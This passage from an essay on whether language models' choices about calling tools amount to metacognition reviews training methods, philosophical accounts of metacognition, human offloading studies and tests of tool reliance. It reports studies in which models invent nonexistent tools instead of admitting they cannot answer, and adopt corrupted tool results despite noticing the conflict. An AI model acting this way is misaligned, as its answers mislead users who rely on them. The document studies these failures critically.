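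Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same base model did not lead to this kind of choice, and code use stayed below 5 percent. One possible reason is that the factor *I*(1 − *I*) in the selection equation is less than a fifth of its maximum at *I* = 0.05, so use of even a helpful tool would grow slowly.

Wang, Li and colleagues present AutoCode as a remedy for models' lack of "metacognitive awareness", which they define as the capacity to evaluate one's own capabilities and decide when to use tools. But during training, the procedure evaluates the model's capabilities by running it many times. The model might store the results as facts about types of problem, for example that counting problems are better solved with code and geometry problems with text. Such a model could also choose correctly 89.5 percent of the time, because the test measures how good the choices are, not what they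 are based on.

Fang and Sun's AdaTIR penalizes tool calls on "simple" problems, which are those where more than 20 percent of the model's attempts succeed. On these problems, each tool call reduces a correct attempt's advantage, and the first calls reduce it the most. But the model has access to the interpreter during its attempts, so a problem that it can solve only with code may also count as simple.

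Compared with the GRPO baseline, the penalty reduced the 7B model's calls on GSM8K by 97.6 percent, from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem, while accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 percent. On the 2024 AIME, calls fell by 28.2 percent, from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8 to 37.1 percent. The reduction was much smaller on these harder problems, as the designers intended. They call the target ability "adaptive wisdom" rather than metacognition.

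The AdaTIR model's errors on GSM8K look more like the result of a general habit of not using code on school word problems than of self-monitoring. Fang and Sun sorted both models' failures by cause, leaving out problems that were too hard for both. Not using a tool when it was needed accounted for 91.6 percent of the AdaTIR model's errors, compared with 32.8 percent of the baseline's. A model that could detect its own uncertainty would probably save its few calls for the problems it was about to get wrong. The AdaTIR model made about 2 calls per 100 problems and got about 7 wrong, mostly without calling a tool.

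*Act Wisely*, which makes the boldest claims, trains its model, Metis, with a method called HDPO that uses two separate comparisons. One compares all attempts at a problem by correctness (with a small bonus for correct formatting). The other compares only the correct attempts with each other, and gives each a reward of 1/(*T* + 1), where *T* is its number of tool calls. If three attempts are correct, with 0, 1 and 3 calls, they receive 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The usual comparison with the group average turns these rewards into advantages of about +1.3, −0.3 and −1.1, which get 15 percent of the weight of the correctness comparison. A wrong answer is never rewarded for using fewer calls. If the model can solve a problem only with a tool, every correct attempt includes at least one call, so the second comparison can't favor making none.

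Metis used tools on as few as 2 percent of questions, compared with 98 percent for the same kind of model trained with standard GRPO. In a direct comparison, it was also more accurate on all five benchmarks, scoring, for example, 54.1 percent against 51.0 percent on reasoning questions about scientific charts. When the researchers increased the weight of the efficiency comparison from 15 to 20 percent, accuracy fell on all five benchmarks.

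These results show that the reward works, but other features of the set-up also discouraged tool use. The system prompt told the model to minimise unnecessary tool use and not to call tools "to confirm what you already know". The researchers also removed worked examples that the base model could reliably solve without tools. At a rate of 2 percent, a model that never called a tool would behave identically on nearly every question, so the low rate alone is little evidence of how well Metis chooses when to call one.

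*Act Wisely* relies on selected examples to support its claim that Metis has learned metacognition. In one, the user provides a photograph of the Tomb of Cyrus the Great and asks for the width of its inner chamber in metres. Metis recognises the building, writes that the image does not provide the measurement, and searches the web for it. This is sensible, and it may reflect awareness of what the model does not know. But a rule of searching whenever someone asks for a building's dimensions would have led to the same search.

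## What counts as metacognition

If Metis did search for the tomb's dimensions because something in its activations indicated that it had no figure for them, then a signal about the model's own state guided its use of a tool, as the third premise requires. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about the fourth premise, that this kind of guidance is metacognition.

Four cases bring out the differences:

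- A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is colder than 20 degrees.
- A program stops calling its tool after one call, whatever the problem.
- A model avoids code when the numbers in a problem are short.
- A model avoids code when an internal signal indicates that the answer it would give without code is safe.

The two models may write exactly the same text on every problem, if the short calculations are also the ones they get right.

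### Knowledge about one's own mind

The term "metacognition" grew out of research on memory. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) recounts that in the 1960s the psychologist Joseph Hart studied how people monitor their memory, and that John Flavell later coined "metamemory" for what Hart had found. People who cannot recall a name often feel that they know it. Flavell took this feeling to be a judgement about one's own knowledge, which requires some idea of what knowledge is. Three-year-olds cannot reliably report what they know, so psychologists who followed Flavell concluded that metacognition emerges only towards the end of the preschool years.

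On this account, metacognition is knowledge about cognition, and a person can have it without using it. A pupil who knows that she tends to drop a digit when she carries has metacognitive knowledge even if she never uses a calculator.

A language model could meet this condition rather cheaply. People have often written that language models are bad at long multiplication, and a model trained on such remarks may write "I might get this wrong, so I will use code" without registering anything about the multiplication in front of it. If that counts as knowledge about its own cognition, the model satisfies the fourth premise in Flavell's sense while failing the third. (Whether a model knows anything about its own abilities beyond what is true of models in general is a further question.)

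### Two levels joined by information

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) compare monitoring and control between the object level and the meta level to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. They argue that the meta level's model of the task must change as the work goes on, like a mental simulation. They base this on Conant and Ashby's (1970) result that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process towards a goal. The object level has no model of the meta level.

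Nelson and Narens also describe mechanisms that do not count as metacognition. One has control but no feedback. Another, which they call "spylike", has information about the system but cannot affect it. In a third, the two parts exchange information as equals, so neither is on a higher level.

The program that stops after one call has control without useful feedback, because it registers that a call has happened but not how the solution is going. A model would be like the spy if its activations contained a good estimate of its own accuracy but its choices never depended on that estimate.

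The thermostat gets feedback from a room, but heating a room is not a cognitive process. Connecting the thermostat to a computer would not make it metacognitive. Many processors slow down when they overheat, so a temperature sensor can slow the reasoning of a model that runs on them, but the sensor carries no information about the quality of the reasoning.

### Feelings without concepts

Proust accepts that metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive activity, by which she means activity that aims at information, such as remembering or calculating. But she denies that it always requires concepts of mental states, so an agent can respond to its own uncertainty without thinking "I am uncertain". In what she calls procedural metacognition, unconscious processes pick up features of the attempt itself, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind and how many rival answers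 come with it. The agent has learned from experience which of these features tend to go with success. The features produce a feeling, for example of uncertainty, which guides the decision to continue, stop or try something else.

Proust supports this with studies of young children. In one, children of about three and a half learned which object went with which animal, took a test, and rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not. But they looked longer at the confident faces after correct answers, so some signal of their accuracy affected their behaviour although they could not yet report it.

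If monitoring without concepts is enough, however, metacognition may be everywhere. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objected that the term then becomes trivial. Langland-Hassan makes a similar point in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, noting that swatting a fly also depends on unconscious processes that predict, monitor and correct one another.

Proust replies that in procedural metacognition, the whole agent controls activities that aim at information. A person about to jump a stream normally wonders "Can I jump this?" rather than "Do I know enough to jump?" She adds that the unconscious cues produce conscious feelings, which the agent can use or disregard, whereas in motor control they drive the decision blindly.

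This reply deals with the fly, but it makes language models hard to classify. The model with the internal signal would qualify only if it had conscious feelings. Nobody has established that any language model does, and the model's use of tools does not settle the question. Without the consciousness requirement, the case for calling the signal metacognitive depends on Proust's other two conditions, and it is unclear what "control by the whole agent" means for a network that produces one token at a time.

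*What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* (Comstock, 2019) treats metacognition as conscious by definition. On that view, unconscious or "implicit" metacognition is probably not really metacognition.

### Above and about

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers argues that researchers use "metacognition" for two different things. One is executive processes, which monitor and control other cognitive processes, for example by directing attention. The other is metarepresentational processes, which represent one's own mental states. In humans, metarepresentation accompanies many executive processes, but Carruthers argues that these processes can often operate without it.

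In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) reserve the term "metacognition" for processes that represent other cognitive processes, rather than only monitoring their output. Their main example of the difference is attention. Part of the attentional system monitors things a person is not currently attending to and picks out whatever is relevant, such as a car horn. It responds to what the person hears but does not represent the hearing, and nobody calls it metacognition.

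Carruthers and Williams hold that metacognition must involve some representation of one's own cognition. But they allow that a creature might represent one of its own mental states without recognising it as a mental state, just as someone who sees a dark shape in a forest can think "That might be dangerous" without recognising the shape as a bear.

They argue that many apparent cases of metacognition fail this test because a judgement of risk would explain them just as well. In some animal experiments, for instance, a monkey can decline a difficult trial and so avoid a penalty. It may imagine choosing, expect a bad result and prefer to decline. That expectation is about what will happen, not about the monkey's state of mind. The internal signal in the fourth case can be read the same way, since "this answer is safe" could be a prediction about the answer rather than a representation of the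 model's own uncertainty.

Carruthers and Williams apply a similar argument to memory. They argue that an animal that acts differently depending on whether it remembers something is not necessarily monitoring its memory, because behaving differently in the two situations is just what it is to have or lack a memory.

A language model could also act on its uncertainty without monitoring it. Suppose a model is about to answer 4,837 × 926, and the software always picks the most probable token. The token that opens a block of code has a probability of 30 percent, and the other 70 percent is spread over possible answers. If one answer gets 65 percent, the model writes that answer. If three answers that begin with different tokens get about 23 percent each, the code token is the most probable, and the model writes code. The model therefore uses code exactly when it is uncertain between answers,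 even though nothing in it has assessed that uncertainty.

Proust would not count this as metacognition either. She endorses rules for animal experiments that exclude a response if it is selected only through competition with other responses. So the fourth case requires some part of the model to register the model's uncertainty and change what the model does.

Even then, the signal may be about the problem rather than the model. Langland-Hassan discusses an objection from the psychologist Josef Perner, who compared "this trial is difficult" with "this room is hot". How hot a room feels depends on the person in it, but a remark about the room is not a remark about oneself. Langland-Hassan proposes that judgements of difficulty are an ingredient of metacognition. A person who has the concept of knowledge can follow the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the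 answer", which turns a judgement about the question into knowledge about themselves. On this proposal, a model that acts on a signal of difficulty has one part of metacognition but may lack the rest.

Carruthers and Williams have since widened their account to include simpler forms of metacognition. They now distinguish model-based metacognition, which requires at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents some state or process in oneself without such a model. They argue that many animals have the second kind. For example, curiosity and failed attempts to remember involve a representation whose content is just *unknown*, and decisions about mental effort depend on a signal whose strength represents how heavily the animal's executive resources are engaged. A language model could in principle have signals like these, so the internal signal in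 the fourth case might count as model-free metacognition.

### The gatekeeper

In his earlier work, Carruthers tried to explain animals' behaviour with a "gatekeeper", a mechanism that holds back the stronger of two plans of action when they are too close in strength and starts a search for more information. *Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009) argues in reply that such a mechanism is already metacognition, because it assesses whether the outputs of first-order cognition are likely to produce a correct response and switches strategy if they are not.

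The two sides agree on what the gatekeeper does but describe it differently. Carruthers says it compares the strengths of two plans, both about the world, while Couchman and colleagues say it assesses how good the plans are. A mechanism that holds back whenever two plans are close in strength need not represent anything about correctness. But the case for Couchman and colleagues' description is stronger if the mechanism came to hold back in these cases because they had often led to mistakes.

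Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and Langland-Hassan mentions this as a possible defence of metacognition without concepts. Training could give a signal in a language model such a function, if the signal came to influence the model because it distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. But the same reasoning would apply to the mechanisms that correct a person's aim at a fly, so it brings back the worry that metacognition is everywhere.

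Without a gatekeeper, the code marker in the multiplication example stays at 30 percent and is chosen only because the probability of answering directly is split among different answers. A gatekeeper would respond to that split by raising the marker's probability, say to 60 percent. The text would be the same in both cases, but a researcher could tell them apart by recording the probabilities.

### Definitions for generative models

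Most of these accounts are about people and animals. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) defines metacognition for generative AI. Under its definition, a system is metacognitive if it uses information about "its own states, outputs, and trajectories" to manage what it generates next. The paper states that this does not require consciousness or humanlike access to mental states.

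In their account, a system first produces some intermediate material, such as a draft, a set of sampled answers or an estimate of uncertainty. It then interprets this material as a signal about how the work is going, and a control policy turns the signal into an action, such as revising, stopping or calling a tool. In stronger cases the result also affects later behaviour. Monitoring counts as metacognition only if the resulting information is available for evaluation or control. The steps may be spread across models, tools, users and organisations.

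The definition, read literally, is very easy to meet. Every ordinary language model qualifies because it uses its own earlier output to choose the next token. The program that stops after one call also qualifies, since it uses a fact about its own trajectory, namely that it has already made a call. Even a rule about long numbers would qualify if the model applied it to numbers in its own working and not to numbers in the question.

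Ji and colleagues could reply that counting to one does not evaluate anything. Their sequence includes an evaluation step, and they want to know whether the resulting signal is accurate and leads to helpful actions. This rules out some trivial cases but leaves open how much evaluation is needed. They discuss the objection that their notion is too broad, but treat it mainly as a worry about resource use and endless regulation. They answer that a system can also regulate its own regulation, which does not help decide which systems have metacognition.

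The definition's breadth may not matter for its purpose, which is to help people design and evaluate systems. It would matter in an argument that a particular model has developed metacognition, because nearly every language model already meets the definition before any training on tools.

Older functional definitions also apply to fairly simple systems. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, for example, uses Nelson and Narens's framework to study artificial neural networks evolved in simulation. This broad scope is an objection to the definitions only if one assumes that metacognition must be rare or sophisticated.

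*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* defines metacognition more narrowly, as the ability to be aware of one's own uncertainty and to act on it. This excludes the program with one call, because a count of calls is not a measure of uncertainty. It also excludes models that only imitate uncertainty, and the paper warns that a model might learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something obscure. But the definition leaves the meaning of "aware" fairly open. If a model is aware of its uncertainty whenever a signal of uncertainty affects its behaviour, the model with the internal signal qualifies. If awareness requires more, the definition does not settle the old dispute.

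A simple fix for the broad definition would be to require that the signal carry information about the system's own processing that an observer could not get from the question or the text so far. This condition is close to the third premise, and it excludes the trivial cases without requiring the system to have concepts or consciousness.

### The four cases compared

| Account | Thermostat | Stops after one call | Avoids code for short numbers | Avoids code on an internal signal |
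|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about cognition | No | No | No | Only with a judgement such as "I know this" |
| Two levels | No | No | No | Yes, if the signal is part of a changing model of the task |
| Procedural metacognition | No | No | No | Only if the signal is a conscious feeling |
| Executive control | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Model-based metarepresentation | No | No | No | Only with a model of its own mind |
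| Model-free metarepresentation | No | No | No | Yes, if the signal represents the model's own state |
| Gatekeeper | No | No | No | Yes, if the signal assesses a possible answer |
| Self-governance | No | Yes, read literally | No | Yes |
| Awareness of uncertainty | No | No | No | Yes, if acting on the signal counts as awareness |

Executive control is marked "perhaps" because Carruthers's description of it is ambiguous. Choosing how to solve a problem is an executive task, even if the choice depends on the length of the numbers. But he also describes executive processes as monitoring other cognitive processes, and the short-numbers model monitors only the question.

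Almost all of the disagreement is in the last column. If a model's sensible use of code came from a rule about the length of numbers, it would count as metacognition under hardly any account. So the fourth premise is a serious problem only if the third is true, and a loose definition cannot make up for missing evidence of an internal signal.

### Verbal disagreements and real ones

Much of the dispute between Proust and Carruthers is about words. Both think that animals and young children have states such as curiosity and uncertainty, and that these states guide the search for information without requiring a concept of knowledge. Proust suggests that her account and his may describe almost the same phenomenon under different names. Calling a model's internal signal "procedural metacognition" rather than "first-order risk assessment" would not, on its own, change how we expect the model to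 behave.

The accounts make different predictions about whether the signal that guides a choice also affects how confident people say they are. Carruthers predicted in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that people with poor metarepresentation, for example because of autism, would still decline difficult trials at the right moments but would be worse at judging their uncertainty. When Carruthers and Williams later tested this with Nicholson and others, autistic adults did as well as the comparison group at declining trials but worse at rating their confidence. In both groups, the correlation between the two abilities was close to zero.

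This counts against the idea that one monitoring signal supports both abilities. Noisy measurements can also produce a low correlation, but they do not easily explain why the groups differed on only one of the tasks. The result is consistent with Proust's view, because she too expects procedural metacognition and explicit judgement to dissociate. Carruthers and Williams concede that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to think so.

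Similarly, a language model might call its tool at the right moments and still describe its needs badly, or the reverse. *To Call or Not to Call* found a mismatch between models' reported need for a tool and their actual calls, which suggests that a test of one ability cannot replace a test of the other.

There is also disagreement about what the signal tracks. If an infant searches for a toy only because its memory of the hiding place is strong, the infant doesn't need to monitor that memory. Proust cites an experiment in which infants aged 12 and 18 months pointed to whichever of two boxes they thought a toy was hidden in. The toy was out of reach in a secret pocket, so the researchers could measure how long each infant kept searching. Proust argues that if memory strength alone determined search time, it should depend only on how long the infant had to wait before pointing. It also depended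 on whether the infant had pointed to the right box, which she takes as evidence of monitoring. But memories can differ in strength after the same wait, and a stronger memory would lead to both more correct choices and longer searches, so the experiment does not clearly rule out the simpler explanation.

It is less clear what metarepresentation would add to a model's behaviour. A model that represents "I do not know this product" could perhaps combine that with a warning that the interpreter is faulty, and decide to do the calculation twice by hand. A simple signal might only make the model more likely to use code. But Langland-Hassan doubts that thinking about one's own mental states enables much that simpler processes cannot do. Proust credits it with letting us refrain from acting on impulse, for instance, but a strong competing desire could have the same effect. Until someone specifies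 a task that requires metarepresentation, the difference between the strict and the looser accounts will be hard to test.

### Calibration, error messages and self-reports

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that it is right 60 percent of the time when it is 60 percent confident. Calibration is not the same as metacognition. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a model that is 60 percent confident in every answer and gets 60 percent of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide which problems need code.

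That decision requires discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For factual questions, the paper finds that models' confidence scores usually have an AUC between about 0.70 and 0.85, well below what reliable decisions would need. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, a model that was wrong on 25 percent of questions could reduce this to 5 percent by refusing to answer when unsure, but only by also withholding 52 percent of its correct answers. A model that used a tool in these cases instead of refusing would make many unnecessary calls.

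Good discrimination doesn't prove metacognition either, since the length of the numbers might also separate right answers from wrong ones. And real metacognition can be badly calibrated. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, but then recalled only 49 percent. Although they did it badly, they were monitoring their learning and using the result to decide when to stop.

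Correcting a mistake after an error message is also easy to confuse with metacognition. An error message about a missing function led ReTool's model to write "Oops". In Proust's terms, that message was external feedback, because it came from the environment and not from the model's own activity. Noticing the missing function before running the program would be better evidence of monitoring.

Reports about one's own thinking are indirect evidence of it. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope, and recommend studying its distortions, as an expert in optics would, rather than taking the image at face value, as an astronomer might. Carruthers and Williams are more sceptical. People who decline a difficult trial often say they did so because they felt uncertain, but people are poor at identifying the causes of their own actions. They may be interpreting their behaviour afterwards,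 much as they would someone else's.

A language model's reports can also mislead because it has learned from text in which people express doubt. "I'm not sure about this multiplication" may reflect the model's state or only the way people write about multiplication. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* proposes a testable standard for such statements. A model that says it is uncertain should be likely to give a conflicting answer when asked again. Even if a statement meets this standard, it may not be what led the model to call a tool.

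### Metacognition and consciousness

Researchers have often treated metacognition as a possible sign of consciousness in animals. Shea and Heyes (2010), in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, start from an experiment by Robert Hampton which suggests that a rhesus macaque could predict whether it would pass a memory test. They do not think this is enough to show consciousness, because they find it implausible that merely representing one's own mental states requires it. They argue that good evidence would be a memory trace that lets an animal use information about something it perceived earlier to guide a range of behaviours. Researchers could test for this by checking whether success on one metamemory task carries over to new ones.

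The main objection is that flexible use of a memory may require neither metacognition nor consciousness. Carruthers and Williams hold that an animal can pass Hampton's test by having a memory, without monitoring it, and the same could be true of a series of new tests. Shea and Heyes might accept this and still regard flexible memory as evidence of consciousness, but then they need a reason to think that flexibility and experience go together. For animals, they can cite evolutionary continuity with humans, which they already consider a good reason to think that many animals are conscious. Language models lack this continuity, yet they routinely use a fact from earlier in a text to answer questions, write code or translate. Applying the criterion to them would mean either accepting that a great many are probably conscious or explaining why the same flexibility is weaker evidence in a machine.

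## What a model would have to know about its own tools

The fifth premise is that the model's metacognition is about its own tools, or what Li and colleagues call "tool utility". But how useful an interpreter is on a given problem depends only partly on the model.

### Four things to know

A model deciding whether to write code for 4,837 × 926 could go by any of these:

- General difficulty is how hard the problem is for anyone.
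- Unaided ability is how likely this model is to get the answer right in text.
- Tool capability is what the interpreter can do, and how reliably it does it.
- Skill with the tool is how likely this model is to write a correct program and make proper use of the output.

Only a model's unaided ability and its skill with the tool are facts about the model itself. Anyone can judge a problem's general difficulty from the problem, and the interpreter can do the same things whichever model calls it. A model might also know one of these four things without the others, just as a pupil can know what her calculator does without realising how often she mistypes.

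### When a call is worth making

A call is worth making if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than it costs:

success with the tool − success without it > cost of the call

The cost stands for the time and text that a call uses up, measured as the gain in accuracy that would just make up for them. Take two models that both face 4,837 × 926, with invented figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
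|---|---|---|
| Success without the tool | 55% | 98% |
| Success with the tool | 97% | 99% |
| Gain from the tool | 42 points | 1 point |
| Cost of the call | 5 points | 5 points |
| Right choice | Write code | Answer in text |

Both models face the same problem, so its general difficulty cannot explain why they should choose differently. But if training had given each model a rule with a different cut-off for the length of the numbers, both could still choose correctly without knowing their own limits.

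Real models do not always call a tool when they need one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model with a calculator may work out a small multiplication itself and get it wrong, or may skip the call to save space in its context (the text it can take in at once).

The rule also shows why unaided ability is not enough to identify unnecessary calls, since whether a call is worthwhile also depends on its cost and on the model's success with the tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* estimates unaided ability from 1,024 attempts per problem, but acknowledges that this estimate cannot pinpoint when a call becomes worthwhile. It assumes only that a model should make fewer calls on problems it solves more often without tools.

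Because ToRL's standard runs rewarded only correct answers, training favoured code even for a gain as small as Model B's one point. But the cap of one call meant that a response that used its call on an easy sum could not use it for a harder one later.

Success with the tool depends on three steps. The model has to write a correct program, the interpreter has to return the correct result, and the model has to use that result properly. If Model A manages the first step 99 percent of the time and the third 98 percent of the time, and the interpreter is always right, Model A succeeds in about 97 percent of cases (0.99 × 1 × 0.98). If the interpreter instead returned wrong results half the time and Model A never noticed, success would fall to about 49 percent. That is less than the 55 percent Model A achieves without the tool, so it should stop calling it.

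Success would fall by the same amount if the interpreter worked perfectly but Model A wrote a correct program only half the time. A model that had learned only that code tends to fail on such problems would choose correctly in both cases, without knowing whether its own programs or the interpreter caused the failures.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the world

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, call this problem fault assignment. An error can come from what the model gives the tool, from gaps in the surrounding information, or from the tool itself. "This interpreter rounds badly" is a judgement about the software and would be just as true for any other model that used it, whereas "My programs for this kind of problem are usually wrong" is a judgement about the model itself.

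On most accounts, then, knowing how reliable the interpreter is does not count as metacognition, just as knowing that a colleague is careless does not. One could object that the interpreter is part of the thinker.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can include objects outside the head. In their main example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to know. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts what he reads without checking.

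People do seem to trust such aids in this way. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, participants rarely noticed when experimenters altered their externally stored information, and often came to remember items the experimenters had inserted.

An interpreter could meet similar conditions, because its output becomes part of the text in which the model reasons. The interpreter is also part of the agent if an agent is defined as the model plus its harness. If the interpreter is part of the thinker, then monitoring its reliability means the thinker is monitoring part of itself, which could count as metacognition.

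The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a cognitive process with being part of one. Otto's thinking depends on his notebook, but it also depends on his blood supply, and that dependence doesn't make either one part of his thinking. Similarly, a code interpreter would multiply the same numbers in the same way for a person at a keyboard as it would for a model.

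The extended mind is also an awkward defence of the fifth premise. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it without checking, so the better the evidence that a model evaluates its tool, the less the tool resembles the notebook. Clark and Chalmers could reply that people sometimes doubt their memories too, and the memories are still theirs. Even so, the metacognition would belong to the model and interpreter together, while Li and colleagues' claim was about what the model had learned.

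### How people decide to use an aid

People make similar decisions about whether to use an aid. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define the term as the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as setting a phone reminder or tilting one's head to look at a rotated image. They argue that people decide whether to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and that these judgments can be wrong.

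Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, studied when people set reminders, using 363 online participants. On each trial, participants dragged ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but had to remember to take three of them to other edges. They relied on memory in the first phase, but in the second they could set reminders by moving the three circles close to the correct edges in advance. Boldt and Gilbert explained this method to one group and left the other to discover it. In both groups, people who were less confident in their memory set more reminders, regardless of how good their memory actually was.

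Boldt and Gilbert review earlier experiments that separate confidence from ability even more clearly. In one, people's confidence on an unrelated visual task predicted how often they set reminders. In another, people reading tilted text turned their heads more in the condition that seemed harder to them, which was not necessarily the harder one.

These errors can be systematic. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, 52 participants predicted lower scores than they achieved, whether they had two, four or six things to remember. Someone who underestimates their memory this way will overestimate how much a reminder helps, and so will set reminders they do not need.

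People also seem to consider how much an aid will help. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants learned word pairs and could save some of them on a computer. Their confidence in their memory predicted whether they used the saved pairs in a later test. The researchers explained the results with a mathematical model that included how much people believed the saved pairs would improve their performance. This belief corresponds to the gain in the decision rule.

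Confidence can diverge from ability, so a language model that makes unnecessary tool calls may be judging its own ability inaccurately rather than not judging it at all. A confidence rating may also take available tools into account. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, people who had to send an email later gave an average confidence of 89 if they had a reminder and 65 if they did not. The higher rating presumably describes the person together with the reminder. Similarly, a language model's confidence while it has access to an interpreter may be a poor measure of its unaided ability.

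### Learning what an undocumented tool does

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn what a tool does by using it. In one of its three environments, functions have meaningless names and no descriptions. In another, a model playing chess chooses each turn between unlabelled chess programs, which differ either in strength or in the phase of the game they specialise in. The third has unlabelled search tools that cover different subject areas.

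In a method called ToolObserver, a model attempts some tasks, and an editor model uses the record of those attempts to rewrite the tool descriptions for the next attempt. GPT-5 started with only meaningless function names and eventually completed 80 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent for an earlier method that tried out each tool in isolation.

The chess programs were harder to learn about. When the programs specialised in different phases of the game, GPT-5 chose the best one 24 percent of the time without descriptions, 40 percent with ToolObserver's descriptions and 64 percent with accurate ones. When they differed in strength, ToolObserver's descriptions raised the figure only from 25 to 29 percent, while accurate ones raised it to 100 percent.

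This is a test of tool capability. The model's weights do not change, and it records what it learns in a written description that any other model could read. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini completed 62 percent of tasks with descriptions written by GPT-5 and 54 percent with its own. The descriptions could include warnings about a particular model's habits, but if they work better when another model writes them, they are probably more about the tools than about the model using them.

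### Inventing tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models recognise that they lack a suitable tool. They wrote questions that each required one of 296 tools, such as a question about the current time in a particular village. They then gave the model either no tools or a single irrelevant one. The right response was for the model to admit that it could not answer. Another language model judged how often it instead invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

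When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, these false calls became more common in both conditions as the reward rose. The same happened when they trained it with GRPO on the school math word problems in GSM8K, which involved no tools.

Comparisons between existing models also mostly link reasoning to more false calls. With no tools available, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made false calls on 34.8 percent of questions, compared with 74.3 percent for a model of the same size that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Those two models differ in other ways, but Qwen3-8B allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised false calls from 36.2 to 56.8 percent when an irrelevant tool was available. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1 to 5.4 percent, a difference of about four questions.

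The experiment mainly tests tool capability, in the basic sense of knowing which tools exist and what they are for. It also involves unaided ability, because a model that recognised it could not know the time would have a reason to say so. The GSM8K result is some evidence against Li and colleagues' claim, since they also used GRPO on mathematics problems. But their model had a working interpreter throughout training, so it may have learned more about that one tool.

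### Trusting wrong results

A model also has to decide what to do when a tool's result conflicts with its own belief. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* argues that awareness of uncertainty should govern this decision too. Several groups have tested how models handle such conflicts by making tools return wrong results without an error message.

People often fail to notice when a tool gives them a wrong answer. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave 120 students an on-screen calculator that added 15 percent to two of six answers, so that 1,994 − 1,942 came out as 60. Among those who used the calculator, 21 percent rechecked or overrode the first wrong answer, and 7 percent the second. Students with better number skills were more likely to become suspicious, but no less likely to use the calculator. Choosing a tool and evaluating its output may therefore draw on different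 knowledge.

Sun and colleagues gave five language models a similar broken calculator for 300 short equations. The models were up to 47 percent less accurate than they were without a calculator, although a warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of them considerably. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. They were better at rejecting wrong answers to equations they could solve themselves, which suggests that they drew on their unaided ability. But they were also worse at it when the numbers were large, which makes equations harder in general. Sun and colleagues examined the two patterns separately, so either could partly explain the other.

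In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions, first without tools and then with a code executor. They changed the executor's output by 1 to 100 percent and reversed its sign half the time. On average, models gave the corrupted result on 33.5 percent of the problems they had solved unaided in at least two of three attempts. The rate was 4.7 percent for Muse Glimmer-30B and 60.2 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, even though GPT-5.4-nano's unaided accuracy was 93.6 percent.

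Real interpreters almost never miscalculate, so it is often sensible for a model to trust one over its own arithmetic. But that does not excuse all of these errors, because the models also adopted 24.5 percent of results that were wrong by a factor of between 2 and 101. They also rarely accepted the wrong numbers from other sources. Across six models, the average adoption rate was 40.2 percent when the number came from a tool call and 1.8 percent when the user provided it, though these conditions also differed in whether the model had access to tools.

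The study tests how a model weighs its unaided ability against the tool's. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a corrupted tool result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 percent of cases, respectively, and the correct value in 73 and 64 percent. The models therefore often used the tool's wrong result even though they had the information they needed to reject it.

Models are much more likely to notice a tool failure when it produces an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials in which six models did tasks such as booking travel or managing files. The models treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an explicit error and 58.8 percent of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections may have been false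 alarms. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than otherwise similar models, although they changed their next step more often. *When Tools Fail* (2026) likewise found that recovery rates were 37.15 percent lower after silent faults than after explicit errors. Both studies test tool capability, specifically whether a model can tell that a tool is malfunctioning.

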